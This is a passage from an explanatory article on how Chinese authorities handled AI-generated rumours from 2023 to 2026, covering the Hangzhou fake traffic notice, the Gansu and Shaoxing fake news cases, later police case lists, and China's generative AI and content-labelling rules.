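On 16 February people in Hangzhou were still sharing the screenshot as real, and the radio station did not name ChatGPT until the next day. The Beijing police seem to have had something other than the Hangzhou notice in mind, because their post mentioned tests in which "research institutes" asked ChatGPT conspiracy-related questions and got compelling answers without sources, which sounds very much like NewsGuard's test of January 2023.

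The authorities were already pursuing online rumours of all kinds. According to Sixth Tone, the CAC handled 172 million cases of illegal and inappropriate information in 2022, 3.6% more than in 2021, and regulators had promised to focus on the sources of rumours.

### The 2023 rules on generative AI

The CAC published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than eight weeks after the screenshot spread. The draft, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, required generated content to be "true and accurate" and made providers responsible as the producers of whatever their products generated. If a product generated something forbidden, the provider had three months to retrain it to prevent a repeat. Read strictly, the draft would have made a chatbot's operator answerable for an invented traffic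 notice that a user had asked for.

Jeremy Daum, a Yale specialist in Chinese law, told The China Project that truth was not always a sensible standard, and asked whether the Mona Lisa was true and accurate. He thought the drafters really wanted to limit deception and confusion, which depend more on how people present content than on the content itself. The Hangzhou text is a good example, because it was harmless when shown with the resident's request to ChatGPT.

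The final version took effect on 15 August 2023. As translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), it only requires effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable, though it still bans fake and harmful information. It also drops the draft's fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. A new article on services from abroad best fits the Hangzhou case. If such a service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which presumably means blocking. But China was already blocking ChatGPT by May.

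Neither version mentions Hangzhou. That alone is weak evidence, because regulations seldom name the incidents behind them, but the CAC also explained its reasons in a published question-and-answer text. It cited instructions from Xi Jinping and the party leadership, problems caused by the technology, and the need to carry out existing laws. Among the problems, it listed false information, without any example, alongside privacy, data security and bias.

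New chatbots explain the timing of the draft rules better than the Hangzhou notice does. Baidu unveiled its chatbot in March and Alibaba announced one in April, and the draft would have required a security assessment before companies offered such services to the public.

### The Gansu train crash

Eleven weeks after the Hangzhou incident, police in the north-western province of Gansu detained someone over the use of ChatGPT, apparently the first such detention to be publicised in China.

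The case began on 25 April 2023, when internet police in Kongtong, a district of Pingliang in Gansu province, found an article reporting nine deaths in a local train accident that had never happened. The story had drawn about 15,000 views on Baijiahao, Baidu's blogging platform. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Man Uses ChatGPT To Create Fake News, Arrested* (2023) reported that 21 accounts there had posted it, and that other versions placed the crash in Lanzhou, Longnan, Dingxi and Qingyang, also in Gansu.

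Police traced the accounts to a company owned by a man surnamed Hong, who lived in Dongguan in southern China. They searched his home and detained him on 5 May. Hong told them he had given ChatGPT material from stories that had trended in China over the past few years and had it write new articles. Baijiahao checks for duplicate posts, so he used ChatGPT to vary the text. This let him post essentially the same story on many accounts and earn money from the clicks. The police did not disclose how much he earned.

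The police held Hong on suspicion of picking quarrels and provoking trouble. Many headlines called this an arrest, but the police had taken "criminal coercive measures", their term for temporary limits on a suspect's freedom (Hamilton, 2023, *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story*). The investigation was still open when they announced the case on 7 May.

| | Hangzhou | Gansu |
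|---|---|---|
| Motive | Apparently to try out ChatGPT and show the result | Income from clicks |
| Subject | An end to driving limits | Nine deaths in a train crash |
| How the author spread it | Probably in one chat group | Several versions on 21 accounts |
| Known reach | Nobody counted the people who saw the screenshot | About 15,000 views |
| Outcome | An apology and no reported charge | Detention on suspicion of a crime |

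Motive is a better explanation than reach for why the outcomes differed so much. Hong's business depended on readers taking the story for news. The story's fifteen thousand views were very few for a large Chinese platform, and the Hangzhou screenshot may well have had a bigger audience. The subject of Hong's story was also far more sensitive, because a fatal train collision near Wenzhou in 2011 had caused public anger about how little the authorities disclosed.

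Sixth Tone mentioned the Hangzhou notice in its report on Hong, but no outlet reported that the Gansu police had done so. The police had found Hong's story during a three-month campaign against vulgar and fake content. In the South China Morning Post article *ChatGPT*, Zheng instead connected the case with the deep synthesis rules, describing the detention as the first made public since the rules took effect in January.

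Daum thought Hong would have been in the same trouble without AI, but accepted that AI made such content cheaper and easier to produce. He added that because Hong had used ChatGPT, the case might help draw attention to the new rules. Donald Clarke, a Chinese law specialist at George Washington University, argued that ChatGPT let people get an unwelcome story past the censors by rewording it again and again. Without it, Hong could have rewritten the story 100 times himself or hired 100 people to do it, but that would have taken a lot of time or money.

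Daum and Clarke can both be right, because Daum is discussing what the law forbids and Clarke how hard it is to enforce. The Gansu case only partly supports Clarke, since Hong was evading a check for duplicate articles rather than political censorship, and the police found the story anyway. Rewording played no part in Hangzhou, where people forwarded a picture of one fixed text.

### The fake fire in Shaoxing

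Police in Shaoxing, another city in Zhejiang, uncovered a much larger operation that June. According to *Gang uses artificial intelligence to profit off fake videos* (Ma, 2023), they found a video on 2 June of a fire that never happened at a local industrial park. They arrested three suspects three days later. The technology company behind the video had bought more than 1,500 video accounts and published more than 3,000 fake or unverified videos. Ma wrote that the company used ChatGPT to add false captions to videos found online, but Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* (2025) described the fire video itself as AI-made. A court sentenced two people to 13 months in prison each.

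Ma called the case "the first of its kind in Zhejiang", although Hangzhou is the capital of Zhejiang and Ma had covered the notice there for the same newspaper in February. The phrase most likely referred to gangs making money from AI-assisted fakes, which would exclude the resident's experiment. That reading fits the lack of any reported charge in Hangzhou, but it doesn't show that the Hangzhou police found no violation, because the two cases would still have differed if the resident had been fined or reprimanded. It is unclear whether the phrase came from the police, Ma or The Paper, the news outlet Ma's article drew on.

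### Later cases

In 2025 the CAC and a national science association published a set of typical AI-made rumours as a reference for future regulation. One was similar in subject to the Hangzhou notice. After Guangzhou introduced limits on electric bicycles in December 2023, a group based in Sichuan used AI to write articles claiming that the city would be the first in China to ban food delivery. Police opened a criminal investigation into the group, which had hired part-time workers to produce rumours in bulk. The Hangzhou notice is not among the cases that Sixth Tone described, though it would have been an obvious choice.

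Another rumour on the list was that 5.2% of Chinese people born in the 1980s had died by 2024. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that the figure probably came from an AI calculation error. Police detained three people over it and warned six others who had spread it further. The rumour clause requires intent, but Sixth Tone did not report whether any of them knew the number was wrong.

The fakes closest in form to the Hangzhou notice were among 15 cases of false information about floods and other disasters that the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published in August 2026. According to Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China’s cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026), a man in Shenzhen used AI to alter official typhoon safety notices and posted them to get views. Someone in Qingyuan, also in Guangdong province, used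 AI to make false notices about school and business closures during flooding and spread them on WeChat. Both received administrative penalties. If police dealt with fake official notices in an emergency without a criminal case, it is not surprising that a fake notice about driving limits led to no reported charge.

On 24 November 2026 the bureau published ten more cases, all involving AI. Xinhua's *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026) lists three in which police took criminal coercive measures, over a fake collapse of a glass bridge in Zhangjiajie, a fake flood at a Guangzhou night market, and pictures and videos in which a man posed as a police officer. The other seven ended in administrative penalties. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes one of these, an invented seizure of smuggled rare earths worth 4.6 billion yuan. By the bureau's account,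 nine of the ten cases involved people looking for attention, followers or sales, and in the tenth a fan forged an entertainer's post to vent frustration, so none was a demonstration that spread further than intended.

The bureau's legal note on the ten cases quotes only the rumour clause of the Punishments Law and the Criminal Law's provision on false disaster reports. Neither mentions AI, which supports Daum's 2023 argument.

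Police choose which cases to publish, so the lists cannot show how common AI-made rumours are or whether they are increasing. Police also tend to choose cases that ended in punishment. An inquiry that ended with an apology would do little to deter others, which may be another reason why the Hangzhou case is missing.

The CAC has reported larger figures for the campaign against the misuse of AI that it began in April 2026. In the second stage, which covered false information, it had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts by early September, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). These totals also include violent and vulgar content, impersonation and material harmful to children, and nobody has published a separate count of rumours.

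False policy news remains a problem. A government-backed fact-checking platform named public policy and transport among the main subjects of rumours in May 2026, in a review carried in The Beijing News' *利用AI炮制虚假信息 严重误导公众干扰秩序 多部门联动整治谣言乱象* (2026). In one rumour, bloggers used AI to invent a national rule on how banks calculate interest on savings.

### Would AI labels have stopped the Hangzhou text?

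Since 1 September 2025, China has required labels on AI-generated content. The CAC wanted to stop the misuse of generative AI and the spread of false information, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The CAC again named no incident in its official explanation, which is reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. Geopolitechs gave its own examples, including a rumour about a celebrity's gambling losses in March 2025, two years after the Hangzhou notice, for which police detained a man for eight days.

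The rules, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), require AI providers to add a visible label to the text or beside it in the chat window. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the file), giving their name or code and a reference number. When a user publishes the file, the platform checks for the hidden label and marks the post as AI-generated if it finds one. If there is none, the platform can still mark the post if the user declares that AI made it or if the platform detects a visible label or other traces. Users must make that declaration.

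These steps would have done little against the Hangzhou notice. The rules cover only providers that fall under China's earlier AI regulations, so ChatGPT's answer would probably have carried no Chinese label. The companies that Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) named as complying, such as DeepSeek and Douyin, are all Chinese.

With a Chinese chatbot, whether the visible label survived a screenshot would depend on where it was. If it sat beside the answer, a screenshot of the text alone would leave it out. The rules forbid people to remove labels maliciously, but a neighbour who crops a picture to make it easier to read isn't acting maliciously. A label at the beginning or end of the text would be more likely to survive. The screenshot would probably lose the hidden label. Hidden labels within the wording of the text might have survived, but the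 CAC chose not to require them because they were still technically difficult.

WeChat would then have had to recognise a picture of ordinary official prose as AI-made, and the rules require a warning only if the platform detects signs of AI generation. A declaration by the resident seems more likely to have worked, since the resident knew where the text came from and apparently didn't want to hide it. But a message to a closed group may not count as publishing, and anyone who saved and reposted the picture believing it was real would have had nothing to declare.

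A Chinese chatbot that printed its label inside the text might well have prevented the confusion, because few people would trust a city notice marked "AI". But even in China, not every service complies. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reported that missing labels were among the targets of the first stage of the CAC's 2026 campaign. The rules also let users ask for unlabelled content if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves. The provider must then keep records for at least six months, which helps police trace a rumour, though tracing was not the difficulty in Hangzhou.

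### The dispute over rumour enforcement

Officials defend the enforcement by pointing to harm. In the November 2026 cases, police repeatedly cited public panic and said the altered typhoon notices had affected relief work. The published account does not explain how, but the claim is plausible because people act on safety notices, and a false one could send them to the wrong place. The fake Hangzhou notice carried much less risk, since the worst likely result was a fine for driving on the wrong day.

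Critics object to how officials decide what counts as a rumour. A month before the Hangzhou affair, the CAC began a clean-up of online "rumors" about the pandemic that included people's "personal experiences with the virus", according to Freedom House's *Beijing’s impact on AI-generated content, COVID-19 deaths, Alibaba “golden shares”* (2023). China had reported 83,150 COVID-19 deaths by 9 February 2023, while the academic studies that Freedom House cited estimated between 1 million and 1.5 million. When the official count is disputed like this, police can treat a true account from a hospital or crematorium as false because it contradicts the official version. Police had earlier reprimanded Li Wenliang over a warning that proved largely right.

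This criticism hardly applies to the Hangzhou inquiry. The city government knew whether it had changed its driving rules, and anyone could see on 1 March whether the text had been true. The criticism matters more when the authorities control the facts and are slow to release them. When a fire killed patients at a Beijing hospital in April 2023, censors quickly removed posts about it, and state-approved media took hours to report it. People who waited for official confirmation, as the police advise, would have learned nothing about the fire during those hours.
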